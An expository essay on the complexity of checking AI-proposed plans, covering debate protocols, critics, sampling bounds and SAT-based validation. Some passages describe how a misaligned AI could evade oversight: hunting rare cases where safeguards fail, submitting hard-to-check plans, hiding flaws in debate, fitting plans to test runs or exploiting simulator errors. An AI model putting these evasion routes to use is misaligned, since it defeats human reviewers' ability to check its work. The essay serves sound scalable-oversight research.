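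In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply the halting argument to current AI agents, which are language models that can run programs. Their example is an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe means predicting whether the first program halts. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, as is checking looping plans in compact models.

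A reviewer could reject this agent without predicting anything, because its instructions include the dangerous program. Franco and Gershenson argue more broadly that every dangerous program has infinitely many equivalents and that no filter can recognise them all. A filter could still reject every program outside a small set that it recognises as safe, but it would also reject many harmless programs, which would make the agent less useful.

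All these hardness results concern the worst case. Yao defends this focus by arguing that a capable AI with the wrong goals will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so average performance offers little reassurance. This is a good reason to require that a plan work from every starting state, including unlikely ones, but a weaker reason to expect reviewers to face the plans that are hardest to check. An AI could deliberately submit such plans, but a reviewer who refuses any plan that exceeds the budget would lose only the benefit of the refused plans. Intractability becomes dangerous when people have to accept a plan they could not check, or when they mistake an incomplete check for a complete one.

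## Refuting a plan with one counterexample

A reviewer who can't validate a conformant plan may still be able to reject it, because every bad plan fails from at least one possible starting state. For the 20-step plan with 100 unknown facts, that state is only a list of 100 true-or-false values, and simulating the plan from it takes 20 steps.

The reviewer has to check a counterexample against the starting knowledge as well as simulate the plan from it. Suppose the robot knows that at least one of the shelves A, B and C holds a parcel, and the planner proposes "reach into A, reach into B". A critic objects that the plan fails if all three shelves are empty. The reviewer can ignore this objection because the starting knowledge rules that state out. If the critic instead names the state in which only shelf C holds a parcel, the starting knowledge allows it and the simulation ends without a loaded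 parcel. The reviewer can reject the plan without knowing how the critic found the state or why it objected.

### Planner, critic and reviewer

The procedure has three steps:

1. The planner proposes a plan π of at most k steps.
2. The critic reads π and either names a state s or stays silent.
3. The reviewer rejects π if the starting knowledge allows s and π fails from s, and otherwise accepts π.

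No critic can make the reviewer reject a valid plan, because a valid plan has no refuting state and the reviewer tests every objection. The reviewer can err only by accepting an invalid plan, which happens when the critic doesn't name a refuting state. A perfect critic names one whenever one exists, so the reviewer accepts exactly the valid plans.

A perfect planner proposes a valid plan whenever one exists. If both systems are perfect, the reviewer accepts exactly when some plan works from every possible starting state. The reviewer's decision then answers the Σ2P existence question with at most one simulation. With a weaker planner, an accepted plan is still valid, but if the reviewer rejects a plan, another might still work.

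The critic has to choose after the planner. Beutner and Finkbeiner describe conformant planning as a game between a planner and its environment in which the planner observes nothing. The critic plays the environment and can study the whole plan before choosing the worst starting state. If the critic chose first, the planner could make a plan for that state, and the procedure would instead test whether every starting state has a plan of its own, which is a Π2P question.

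### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced a more general procedure of this kind in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each agent for winning. In one of their examples, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this line of argument, not everything else about the two destinations.

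To study how much such debates could settle, Irving and his co-authors replaced the judge with a polynomial-time program and assumed that both agents play perfectly. Each added statement then raises the class of questions that a debate can answer by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. The planning questions in the last column fit the same pattern:

| Statements | Form | Class | Planning question |
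|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | quick check | P | Does this plan work from the one known starting state? |
| 1 | there is x | NP | Is there a short plan for the one known starting state? |
| 2 | there is x, for all y | Σ2P | Is there a short conformant plan? |
| 3 | there is x, for all y, there is z | Σ3P | Is there a short conformant plan when legal moves are hard to recognise? |
| Polynomially many | alternating throughout | PSPACE | How many of a plan's runs succeed? |

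The debate has two statements, the planner's plan and the critic's objection. Adding a third, the planner's reply, helps in the example of the warehouse that has to rearrange its stock, where the critic has no short proof that the plan gets stuck. If that objection is false, the planner can reply with a permitted arrangement, which the reviewer can check.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because they don't expect practical learning algorithms to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also ran a small experiment in which agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier acting as the judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels.

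The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which it presents as an empirical question. Conformant plans give a reason to doubt this claim, because a planner can propose a bad plan and call it valid with almost no effort, while the critic has to search exponentially many states for the one that refutes it.

### How much the honest side has to compute

Finding a refuting state is NP-hard, because in the x and y construction it can require solving satisfiability. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time critic can find a refuting state every time one exists. The 2018 model avoids this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.

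*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes debates that an honest side can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time on the order of T log T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T.

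The critic and the planner can reduce how much of a simulation the reviewer has to check. If a model is too large for a person to simulate the plan, the critic can write out the whole simulation, starting from the state that it claims refutes the plan, and the planner can point to any line that it disputes. Suppose the simulation takes a million elementary logical operations. A theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time* implies that the reviewer has to read only 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed operation and three for its output and two inputs.

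However, the method does not help the critic find the refuting state. It applies to arguments that careful people could check in full given enough time. A planner can supply such an argument for the robot that clears 20 independent shelves, because 40 short checks cover every case. Nobody knows of such an argument for conformant plans in general.

A constant number of human judgements can also be large. The preprint of the same paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), contains a protocol for questions on which people's answers vary. A debater estimates how many people would agree with a step, and if its opponent objects, the judge polls people to test the estimate. Even if small errors in these estimates do not grow as they carry through to the final result, the protocol's constants require about 20 million answers. The constants were probably chosen for convenience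 in the proof, and a practical version might need far fewer answers.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Sometimes a critic can tell that a plan is bad without being able to name a state that refutes it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. A dishonest debater says that a large number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Its opponent can run a fast test showing that the number is not prime, so at least one of the claims is false. But to find out which one, the opponent would have to factor the number, and no one knows a fast way to do that.

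A planning model can have the same problem. Suppose the unknown facts encode two numbers greater than 1, and the plan fails only if their product is a particular 600-digit number. The critic can use the fast test to learn that a refuting state exists, but must factor the number to name that state.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true instead of having to pick out the false one. The prover earns points by showing that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has no reliable way to find a large error in these estimates, so it gains little by hiding the flaw.

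An honest estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. The theorem's bound on the extra work contains the factor 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim itself, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority stays the same even if a few studies turn out to be flawed. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability because the original had led to an error in the main theorem.

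The claim that a plan works from every starting state is much less stable, since one exception makes it false. A prover could halve a set of 2¹⁰⁰ states 100 times, until each subclaim concerned a single state. The theorem assumes a proof of polynomial length, so it does not cover this case. If its formula still applied, the honest prover would be guaranteed an average reward of only 1/2¹⁰¹, in a game where one round can give a reward of 1. Training could not detect such a small advantage. The protocol keeps a dishonest planner from benefiting from a hidden flaw, but it may also reject a valid plan if its planner has no stable argument for it.

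### When the critic stays silent

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proposes trusting a model's output after training, without asking a human, as long as its opponent does not point out a flaw. But the opponent's silence does not prove that a plan is valid, because the opponent may have failed to find the refuting state or had no reason to report it.

When a critic finds no flaw in a plan, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the critic finds the flaw in a bad plan. Suppose one plan in five is bad. If the critic refutes 90% of the bad plans, about 2.4% of the plans it lets through are bad. If it refutes only 10%, the share is about 18%, close to the 20% with no critic. People can estimate the critic's success rate by testing it on plans with known flaws, but the estimate may be too high for a planner that has learned which flaws the critic misses.

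*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists three assumptions behind debate: both models have the right incentives, they are equally capable, and one of them is truthful. Two copies of one model would be equally capable, but they might overlook the same flaws.

Chen and her co-authors therefore study proofs by a single model that nobody has to trust. Classical complexity theory has such a method, in which a polynomial-time verifier asks a prover random questions and can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The method requires a precisely defined problem, which a formal planning model provides, so in principle a planner could prove without a critic that a conformant plan works from every starting state. But here again the honest planner has the harder task, since it may need exponential time to produce its answers.

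The classical method also fails when the computation consults an oracle that no one can look inside, such as human judgement. Chen and colleagues replace it with protocols for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers, with a sample size on the order of 1/ε.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* reduces the work needed for such checks by restoring the model to a saved state before each question, so its answers can't depend on earlier questions. In one experiment, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to an image classifier to check a majority vote over as many as 67 million of its answers. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that rewinding does not reset.

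These protocols can't replace the critic when a black box determines whether the plan works from each starting state. With 2¹⁰⁰ states, changing a single answer makes a valid plan invalid, so ε has to be below 1/2¹⁰⁰. Finding the one bad state by random sampling would require checking about as many states as the full list contains, but a critic that knows the state can name it.

### Why one failed run does not refute a probabilistic plan

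Suppose a plan involves 40 coin tosses and must succeed with probability above 0.9. If the critic presents one run in which the plan fails, the reviewer learns only that the plan is not certain to succeed. To refute the plan by listing failed runs, the critic would have to list a tenth of all 2⁴⁰ runs, or about 110 billion.

No one knows a shorter refutation that works for every bad plan, and there is good reason to think none exists. PP stays the same when yes and no answers are swapped, so if every plan that misses its threshold had a short refutation, every plan that meets its threshold would have a short proof. PP would then equal both NP and coNP, and by Toda's theorem the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse to NP. The hierarchy would still collapse if the planner and critic were allowed some larger fixed number of statements, because PP would then lie inside one level of it.

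A debate can still settle the question if the number of statements grows with the number of coin tosses. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. One debater states how many primes there are in a range and in each half of it. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. They repeat this with that half until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

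The same method works for the sand castle plan "dig, dig, erect". Each dig takes one coin toss and the attempt to build takes two, so there are 16 equally likely runs, of which seven succeed. With θ = 0.5, the plan needs at least nine. Suppose the planner falsely claims that nine runs succeed:

| Claim in dispute | How the planner divides it | True numbers | The critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
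| 9 of 16 runs succeed | First dig works: 4 of 8. First dig fails: 5 of 8 | 4 and 3 | First dig fails |
| 5 of 8 | Second dig works: 2 of 4. Second dig fails: 3 of 4 | 2 and 1 | Second dig fails |
| 3 of 4 | Third coin heads: 2 of 2. Third coin tails: 1 of 2 | 1 and 0 | Third coin tails |
| 1 of 2 | Fourth coin heads: 1 of 1. Fourth coin tails: 0 of 1 | 0 and 0 | Fourth coin heads |

Without a moat, the attempt succeeds only if both of its coins come up heads. The reviewer simulates the last disputed run, in which both digs fail and the third coin comes up tails. The run produces no castle, so the planner loses. Apart from this simulation, the reviewer only had to check that the two parts of each division add up to the disputed claim.

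With 40 coin tosses, the debate takes 40 rounds and the reviewer still simulates only one run. The two AI systems must do far more. An honest planner needs the exact number of successful runs in every part that the critic might dispute, and an honest critic must identify which part is wrong. If the planner overstates the total by one run in a trillion, a rough estimate won't reveal where the error is. The critic may therefore lose the debate even when it has correctly determined that the plan misses its threshold. In the conformant case, by contrast, the critic wins as soon as it finds one refuting state.

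Much of this difficulty comes from requiring an exact count. According to *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020), estimating such a count to within a small percentage is in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. In principle, a debate of three statements could therefore distinguish a failure probability of one in a trillion from two in a trillion. It could not decide every case very close to the threshold unless the hierarchy collapses.

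In both the conformant and probabilistic settings, finding a plan adds one "there is" to the problem of checking it. The checking problem begins with "for all" in the conformant setting and "for most" in the probabilistic one. *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (2026) treats "for most" as a quantifier of its own.

One counterexample disproves a "for all" claim, so a human reviewer can leave the search to a critic and then check the counterexample without help. A "for most" claim can be true despite billions of exceptions, so finding one does little to refute it. To judge that kind of claim, the reviewer needs a long debate between systems that can count exactly, or has to accept an estimate.

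## Estimating a plan's success by simulation

A reviewer can estimate a plan's probability of success by having a program simulate the plan many times, drawing each random outcome with the probability given in the planning model. The estimate is the share of runs that reach the goal. Littman and colleagues note that a program can generate each next state by setting one fact at a time with a weighted coin toss. A single run therefore takes about as much work as simulating the plan in a fully known model, however many states the plan could pass through.

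### How many runs the reviewer needs

Let ε be the largest error the reviewer will tolerate in the estimate, and δ the chance they will accept of a larger one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance of an error above ε to 2e^(−2mε²) after m independent runs. To keep that chance below δ, the reviewer needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs, which is the form used in *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 1,060 runs, and for ε = 0.01 to about 26,500. Five times the precision takes 25 times as many runs, but reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% does not even double the number.

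The formula doesn't include the number of facts or states. An exhaustive check of the 20-step plan with 100 unknown facts would take 2.5 × 10³¹ simulated steps. If the model includes a probability for each of those facts, 1,060 runs take 21,200 steps.

In the sand castle example with θ = 0.5, the reviewer could accept a plan if more than half of its runs succeed. The estimates then fall in these ranges with a probability of at least 99%:

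| Plan | True success probability | Estimate from 1,060 runs | Estimate from 26,500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig, dig, erect | 0.4375 | 0.39 to 0.49 | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Erect, dig, erect | 0.53125 | 0.48 to 0.58 | 0.52 to 0.54 |
| Dig, erect, erect | 0.5625 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.57 |

With 1,060 runs, the reviewer correctly rejects "dig, dig, erect" and accepts "dig, erect, erect", but could misjudge "erect, dig, erect". With 26,500 runs, all three decisions are reliable.

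The proof that evaluation is PP-hard relies on cases much closer to the threshold. Two plans with 40 coin tosses can fall on either side of θ = 1/2 although their success probabilities differ by less than one in a trillion. Hoeffding's formula gives about 10²⁵ runs to tell them apart, but the tosses have only about 10¹² possible outcomes, so checking every outcome would be quicker. A reviewer who doesn't care about such small differences avoids the cases that make evaluation PP-hard.

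Less extreme near misses also occur. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had language models write controllers, short lists of rules for choosing actions. In their main example, a robot has to visit several goals in order with probability at least 0.8, and one controller achieves only 0.793 for one of these requirements. Detecting this shortfall by simulation would take about 54,000 runs by Hoeffding's formula. The models were small enough that Arya and colleagues could use a program to calculate tight bounds on the probability instead of sampling.

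A reviewer can often stop much earlier than the formula suggests. In *Probabilistic Plan Verification through Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Musliner (2002) check after each run whether the evidence is sufficient. Their example is a plan for an unmanned aircraft that must evade a radar threat, with a maximum failure probability of 0.05. If the true failure probability is in the "indifference region" between 0.04 and 0.06, either decision is acceptable. Outside that region, the chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%. The program accepted the plan after 201 runs, three of which had failed. Under their rule, a plan with no failures passes after 140 runs, and each failure adds about 20. If the true failure probability is close to 0.05, the test takes about 1,000 runs on average.

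Robotics researchers often use far fewer runs. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, runs each policy ten times per task. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, the estimated success rate then has a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points, so *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 runs to draw conclusions about a single task.

### Checking becomes tractable, finding does not

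In the tolerant version of checking, the reviewer must accept plans that succeed with probability at least θ + ε, must reject plans that succeed with probability at most θ − ε, and may decide either way in between. A randomized program can do this in polynomial time with at most a δ chance of error. The tolerance ε can shrink as the model grows, provided that 1/ε grows only polynomially.

In the tolerant version of finding a plan, the planner must decide whether some plan of at most k steps has a success probability of at least θ + ε or every such plan has one of at most θ − ε. This is still NP-hard. Littman and colleagues point out that a fully known model is a special case of a probabilistic one. In a fully known model, every plan succeeds with probability 0 or 1, so with θ = 0.5 no plan is near the threshold, and a tolerance of 0.05 does not make the search easier.

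Finding a plan also becomes no harder than guessing one and then sampling its runs. Theorists call the corresponding complexity class MA, after Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it using random choices. Checking and finding are therefore related much as they are in fully known models.

The gap between checking and finding a plan also depends on a more familiar conjecture for the tolerant tasks than for the exact ones. The exact tasks are in different classes only if PP ≠ NP^PP. The tolerant tasks differ in difficulty if no fast randomised method solves every NP problem, as most theorists believe. If P = NP, both tolerant tasks are tractable, but no one knows whether the exact ones would be too.

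Planning in listed models, which name every state, is easy when nothing is random, so these models need a separate argument. In Littman and colleagues' hardness proof, a plan succeeds if it satisfies a randomly drawn clause. With 1,000 clauses, a plan that fails only one clause succeeds with probability 0.999, so a tolerance of 0.05 would hide the mistake. Finding a plan in a listed model is still NP-hard with θ = 0.94 and ε = 0.05. This follows from Johan Håstad's 1997 proof that, for clauses with three variables, it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses.

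Arya and colleagues measured how much faster it is to check a plan than to find one, using exact calculation instead of sampling. On maps where a robot has to avoid a moving obstacle, checking a stored controller was 15 to 103 times faster than computing a new one for the map. Having a language model write a new controller took a median of 808 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds to check a stored one. These controllers passed the check on about 90% of new maps, compared with at most 77% for controllers produced by other machine-learning methods.

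### Failures too rare to appear

An estimate with an error of 0.01 is precise enough for a plan that has to succeed 90% of the time, but useless for one that may fail only once in a million runs. For very low failure rates, the reviewer can instead ask for a series of runs without a failure. A plan with failure probability p gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn). For p = 1/1,000,000, this falls to 5% at about three million runs, so the reviewer needs about that many runs without a failure to confirm with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million.

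Even a good plan can miss this standard. If the true failure rate is one in ten million, the plan has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million runs. If the reviewer decides in advance to allow one failure, the test takes about 4.7 million runs.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) show in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that a short series of runs gives little information about rare failures. They trained a language model to write code that compares two secret values without revealing anything through its running time. Tests of 2,000 runs typically found no failures either before or after the training, which shows with 95% confidence only that each failure rate is below about 0.15%. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to establish that the training had made failures rarer.

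Simulation needs fewer runs if the reviewer makes failures artificially common and corrects for this afterwards. If a robot's plan fails only when three independent parts, each with a 1/100 chance of breaking, all break in the same run, it fails once in a million runs. The reviewer can raise each part's chance of breaking to 1/2 in the simulation. About one run in eight then fails, and each failed run is given a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or eight in a million, while the other runs count as zero. The expected average over all runs is one in a million, and a thousand runs usually give an estimate within 20% of that.

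This is called importance sampling. Reichherzer and colleagues use a related method on language models. They reverse the effect of the training and continue past the model's state before training, until failures are common. By checking about 1,000 runs for failures, they could estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000. Across a wider set of tests, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method requires the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment before and after training.

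Importance sampling is most useful when the reviewer knows roughly what could go wrong. If the robot's plan also fails when two unusual orders arrive together, raising the failure rates of the three parts won't reveal that. Missing such failures matters more as more people use a system. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion people running AI agents, even a failure probability of one in a billion can produce many failures.

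Approval often also covers repeated attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. In one example, the task has four stages, and the agent fails all ten tests of each. An agent with about a 9% chance of passing each stage would still fail all 40 tests 2.5% of the time.

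The conclusion to draw from the record depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, the record gives 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps the stages it has passed, the record supports the same conclusion for only ten attempts.

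### Why sampling cannot validate conformant plans

A conformant plan has to work from every possible starting state, so the reviewer can't accept even a small failure rate. If the plan fails from only one of 2⁴⁰ states, a million randomly chosen states will include that state with a probability of about one in 1.1 million. A million successful runs show with 95% confidence only that the plan fails from at most about 3.3 million of the 2⁴⁰ states.

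Even this conclusion gives little reassurance, because a conformant model does not include the probability of each starting state. The reviewer may sample all states equally often while the warehouse starts every Monday in the one state where the plan fails. Drawing a random state can also be hard, because finding any state consistent with what is known at the start is a satisfiability problem.

Sampling is still a quick way to reject very bad plans. If a plan fails from a quarter of the possible starting states, a random sample of ten will include at least one of those states 94% of the time.

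### Plans fitted to the test

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a plan chosen without knowledge of how the test runs would turn out. A planner with access to the random outcomes in the reviewer's 1,060 runs can try many plans on them and submit the one that scores best. Suppose it tries 10²⁰ plans that each succeed with probability 0.5 and whose results are independent of one another. The best of them would succeed in about 64% of the runs by luck, so the reviewer would overestimate its success probability by about 0.14. For a plan chosen without that knowledge, the inequality limits the chance of an error above 0.05 to 1%.

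One remedy is to use enough runs to make all the estimates reliable at once. If each of N estimates has a chance of at most δ/N of being too far off, the chance that any of them is too far off is at most δ. This is the union bound, which *3SPO* (2026) combines with Hoeffding's inequality in the same way to compare the possible actions of an AI agent. Replacing δ with δ/N gives

m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

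For N = 10²⁰, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the number of runs rises from 1,060 to about 10,300. The increase is modest because N appears only inside the logarithm. With ten possible actions, each extra step in the plan multiplies N by ten but adds only about 460 runs. About 10,300 stored runs therefore contain enough information to identify a nearly optimal plan among all 10²⁰. The planner still has to search for that plan, and this search makes the tolerant existence problem NP-hard.

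The other remedy is for the reviewer to draw new runs after the planner submits its plan. The plan then can't depend on those runs, so 1,060 are enough again. But a planner that can keep resubmitting gets another chance to pass each time. If each bad plan has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will pass. With about 1,980 new runs per submission, the reviewer can keep the total chance of a misleading estimate at 1% over 100 submissions.

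In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a neural network to control a robot and test it during training in randomly drawn scenarios it has not seen. If the robot violates a safety limit, they add that scenario to the training set and draw new ones for the next test. When a test ends without a violation, they can state with confidence 1 − δ that the probability of a violation is at most ε. For a small drone, this method gave a safe operating region 224 times as large as the one a mathematical proof could certify, but the statistical guarantee allows for exceptions within the region, which a proof would rule out.

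Running a plan again on a familiar task does not show how it will perform on a different one. Arya and colleagues also had language models write controllers for the game Pac-Man that had to keep the probability of a ghost catching the player at or below 0.56. The controllers from their main model met this limit in every training game, which lasted 14 to 18 steps, but in none of the test games, which lasted 50 and 100 steps. This is a harsh test, because even the best possible controller would be only 0.009 below the limit at 50 steps.

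### When the simulator is wrong

Every calculation so far gives the plan's success probability in the simulator. More runs make that estimate more precise, but they don't correct errors in the simulator. For example, if the real gripper drops one parcel in five and the simulated one drops one in ten, a plan with a single attempt will succeed in about 90% of simulated runs, whether there are a thousand or a billion, but its real success rate is 80%.

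Small errors can also add up over a plan. If the simulator picks the wrong next state at most 1% of the time at each step, the estimated success rate of a 20-step plan can be off by up to 20 percentage points. A plan that succeeds in 97% of simulated runs might succeed only 77% of the time in reality. To keep the total error within 5 percentage points, the simulator's error rate must be at most 0.25% per step. Results of this kind are called simulation lemmas, and *CyberWorld* (2026) uses one for AI systems that learn to defend computer networks in a simulator.

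A capable planner makes this problem worse. If it searches for the plan with the highest simulated success probability, it tends to favour plans that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. Running new simulations after the plan is submitted doesn't help, because they contain the same mistakes. Tests outside the simulator can miss problems too. The limits that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate hold only if the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than it was in the tests, and the tests can't establish this.

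Real trials can correct a simulator's average error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested how well a robot arm that had learned to pick up a toy tomato and put it on a plate would do with other objects. They ran the task with 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, and measured the average difference between the scores. They then simulated up to 700 further objects and corrected the average simulated score by that difference.

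The 90% confidence interval for the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.187 wide with the real trials alone. Adding the simulations narrowed it to 0.16, a width that would have taken over 25% more real trials to reach without them. More simulations can narrow the interval further, but only to a limit set by the 60 paired comparisons. Even the narrower interval is too wide to establish that a plan succeeds 95% of the time rather than 90%.

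The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. For the tomato policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Badithela and colleagues also tested a more general robot model, π₀. Its correlation was 0.59, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. When they restricted π₀'s test to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05, so the simulations did not help predict real performance and adding more did not narrow the interval.

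## Checking with solvers and accepting only plans that are cheap to check

A simulation tests one starting state at a time, so it can't confirm that a plan works from all 2¹⁰⁰ states. A SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that satisfy a logical formula, can rule out huge numbers of states in one step. It still needs exponential time in the worst case, but it often finishes within seconds. Reviewers can also avoid hard checks by accepting only plans that pass a stricter test that always runs in polynomial time but rejects some valid plans.

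### Validation as one formula

*Intelligent Belief State Sampling for Conformant Planning* (Grastien and Scala, 2017) describes how to validate a conformant plan using a formula whose solutions are exactly the plan's refuting states. The formula is satisfied when the starting state is consistent with what is known at the start, each later state follows from the one before it, and the plan fails, either because an action's precondition is false or because the last state doesn't meet the goal.

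In the earlier example, the robot knows that at least one of the shelves A, B and C holds a parcel, and the plan is "reach into A, reach into B". Let a, b and c mean that the shelf in question holds a parcel at the start. Let ℓ₀, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ mean that the robot has a parcel at the start, after one step and after two. The solver has to satisfy all of these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
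| a or b or c | At least one shelf holds a parcel |
| not ℓ₀ | The robot starts without one |
| ℓ₁ = (ℓ₀ or a) | Effect of reaching into A |
| ℓ₂ = (ℓ₁ or b) | Effect of reaching into B |
| not ℓ₂ | The plan fails |

If ℓ₂ is false, then ℓ₁ and b are false, and so is a. The first condition then makes c true, so the state in which only shelf C holds a parcel refutes the plan. If the plan also reaches into C, the same reasoning makes c false, which contradicts the first condition. No refuting state exists, so the longer plan is valid.

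With 100 shelves, the same chain of about 100 deductions covers all 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 possible starting states. On harder formulas, the solver has to guess some values. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which choices caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. One such clause can eliminate an enormous number of states, but the solver may need exponentially many clauses.

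Recording every fact after every step takes many variables, but when actions have predictable effects, the starting state determines all the later values. In a model with 100 facts, the solver therefore chooses at most 100 values. Scala and Grastien, in *Non-Deterministic Conformant Planning Using a Counterexample-Guided Incremental Compilation to Classical Planning*, also use a SAT solver to validate plans whose actions have unpredictable outcomes.

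### Proposing plans until one survives

Grastien and Scala use this check in a planner called CPCES. The planner proposes a plan, and the solver looks for a starting state from which the plan fails. If it finds one, the planner has to find a plan that also works from that state. *Sampling Strategies for Conformant Planning* (Grastien and Scala, 2018) gives the example of a robot on a 5 × 5 grid. The robot could start on any of the 25 squares and has to reach the centre, square (2, 2). If it runs into the outer wall, it stays where it is.

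| Proposed plan | Refuting square (column, row) |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | (0, 0) |
| East twice, north twice | (1, 0) |
| West once, east twice, north twice | (4, 4) |
| East four times, west twice, north four times, south twice | none |

The last plan pushes the robot into a corner and then walks it back to the centre. The planner had to consider only three of the 25 squares, and two opposite corners would have been enough, because robots following the same plan on this grid could not overtake one another. If the robots from two opposite corners both finish in the centre, every robot that starts between them must too.

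To propose a plan for several squares at once, CPCES makes one copy of every fact for each square, and each action changes all the copies together. This produces a planning problem with complete knowledge, which existing planning programs can solve. The method becomes impractical beyond a few hundred starting states, but the planner often needs far fewer. For example, five objects that could each be in any of ten locations have 100,000 possible arrangements. Ten of these, each with all five objects in a different one of the ten locations, are enough to force the planner to look for every object in every location.

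For plans of limited length, each round of the loop takes one NP question to find a plan and another to find a state that refutes it. If a polynomial number of rounds were always enough, Σ2P would equal P^NP, which most theorists doubt. If they are right, some models need more rounds than that, and those extra rounds would make up the remaining gap.

Grastien and Scala prove an upper limit on the number of rounds, which depends on how the unknowns interact. On the open grid, the robot's starting column never affects its later row, and its starting row never affects its later column. There are five possible columns and five possible rows, so the loop needs at most 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 rounds. On a 100 × 100 grid, which has 10,000 squares, it needs at most 201. The limit is higher if the grid contains a swamp that traps the robot, because whether the robot gets stuck depends on its row and column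 together.

### How the loop performed

In their 2018 tests, Grastien and Scala gave CPCES up to 80 minutes per problem. It solved 66 of 80 problems from planning competitions, compared with 62 for T1, one of the best other planners at the time. They also measured how long CPCES spent on proposing plans and on checking them:

| Problem | Refuting states needed | Proposing plans | Checking plans |
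|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting coins | 16 | 0.16 s | 0.26 s |
| Looking for and grabbing objects | 10 | 6.25 s | 1.33 s |
| Moving objects, small | 19 | 0.25 s | 0.38 s |
| Moving objects, large | 75 | 2,094 s | 9.24 s |

CPCES checks every plan it proposes, so the last two columns cover the same plans. On the large problem, proposing a plan took more than 200 times as long as checking it. But checking took longer in total on seven of the nine problems with such measurements, so it can still be the slower step on ordinary problems.

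The same is true of a newer planner that also validates plans with a SAT solver, described in *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning* (Fang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025). When a plan fails the check, the planner keeps it and inserts actions so that it also works from the starting state where it failed. On one group of problems, the planner took 36.1 seconds on average, 35.9 of them on checking. With an hour for each problem, it solved 989 of 1,179 test problems, while the best earlier planner solved 784.

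One of these problems had about 10¹⁶ possible starting states. Fang and colleagues report that their planner found a 1,009-step solution in 24 seconds after considering only 84 of them. A person could not check that plan against every starting state, and even an exhaustive simulation would be slow.

General verification tools have done much worse on conformant planning. Beutner and Finkbeiner found that such tools could not solve even medium-sized problems, but they were using the tools to determine whether any plan exists. Reviewers who already have a plan only need to check that it works in every possible case, so this result does not show that the tools would fail at that check.

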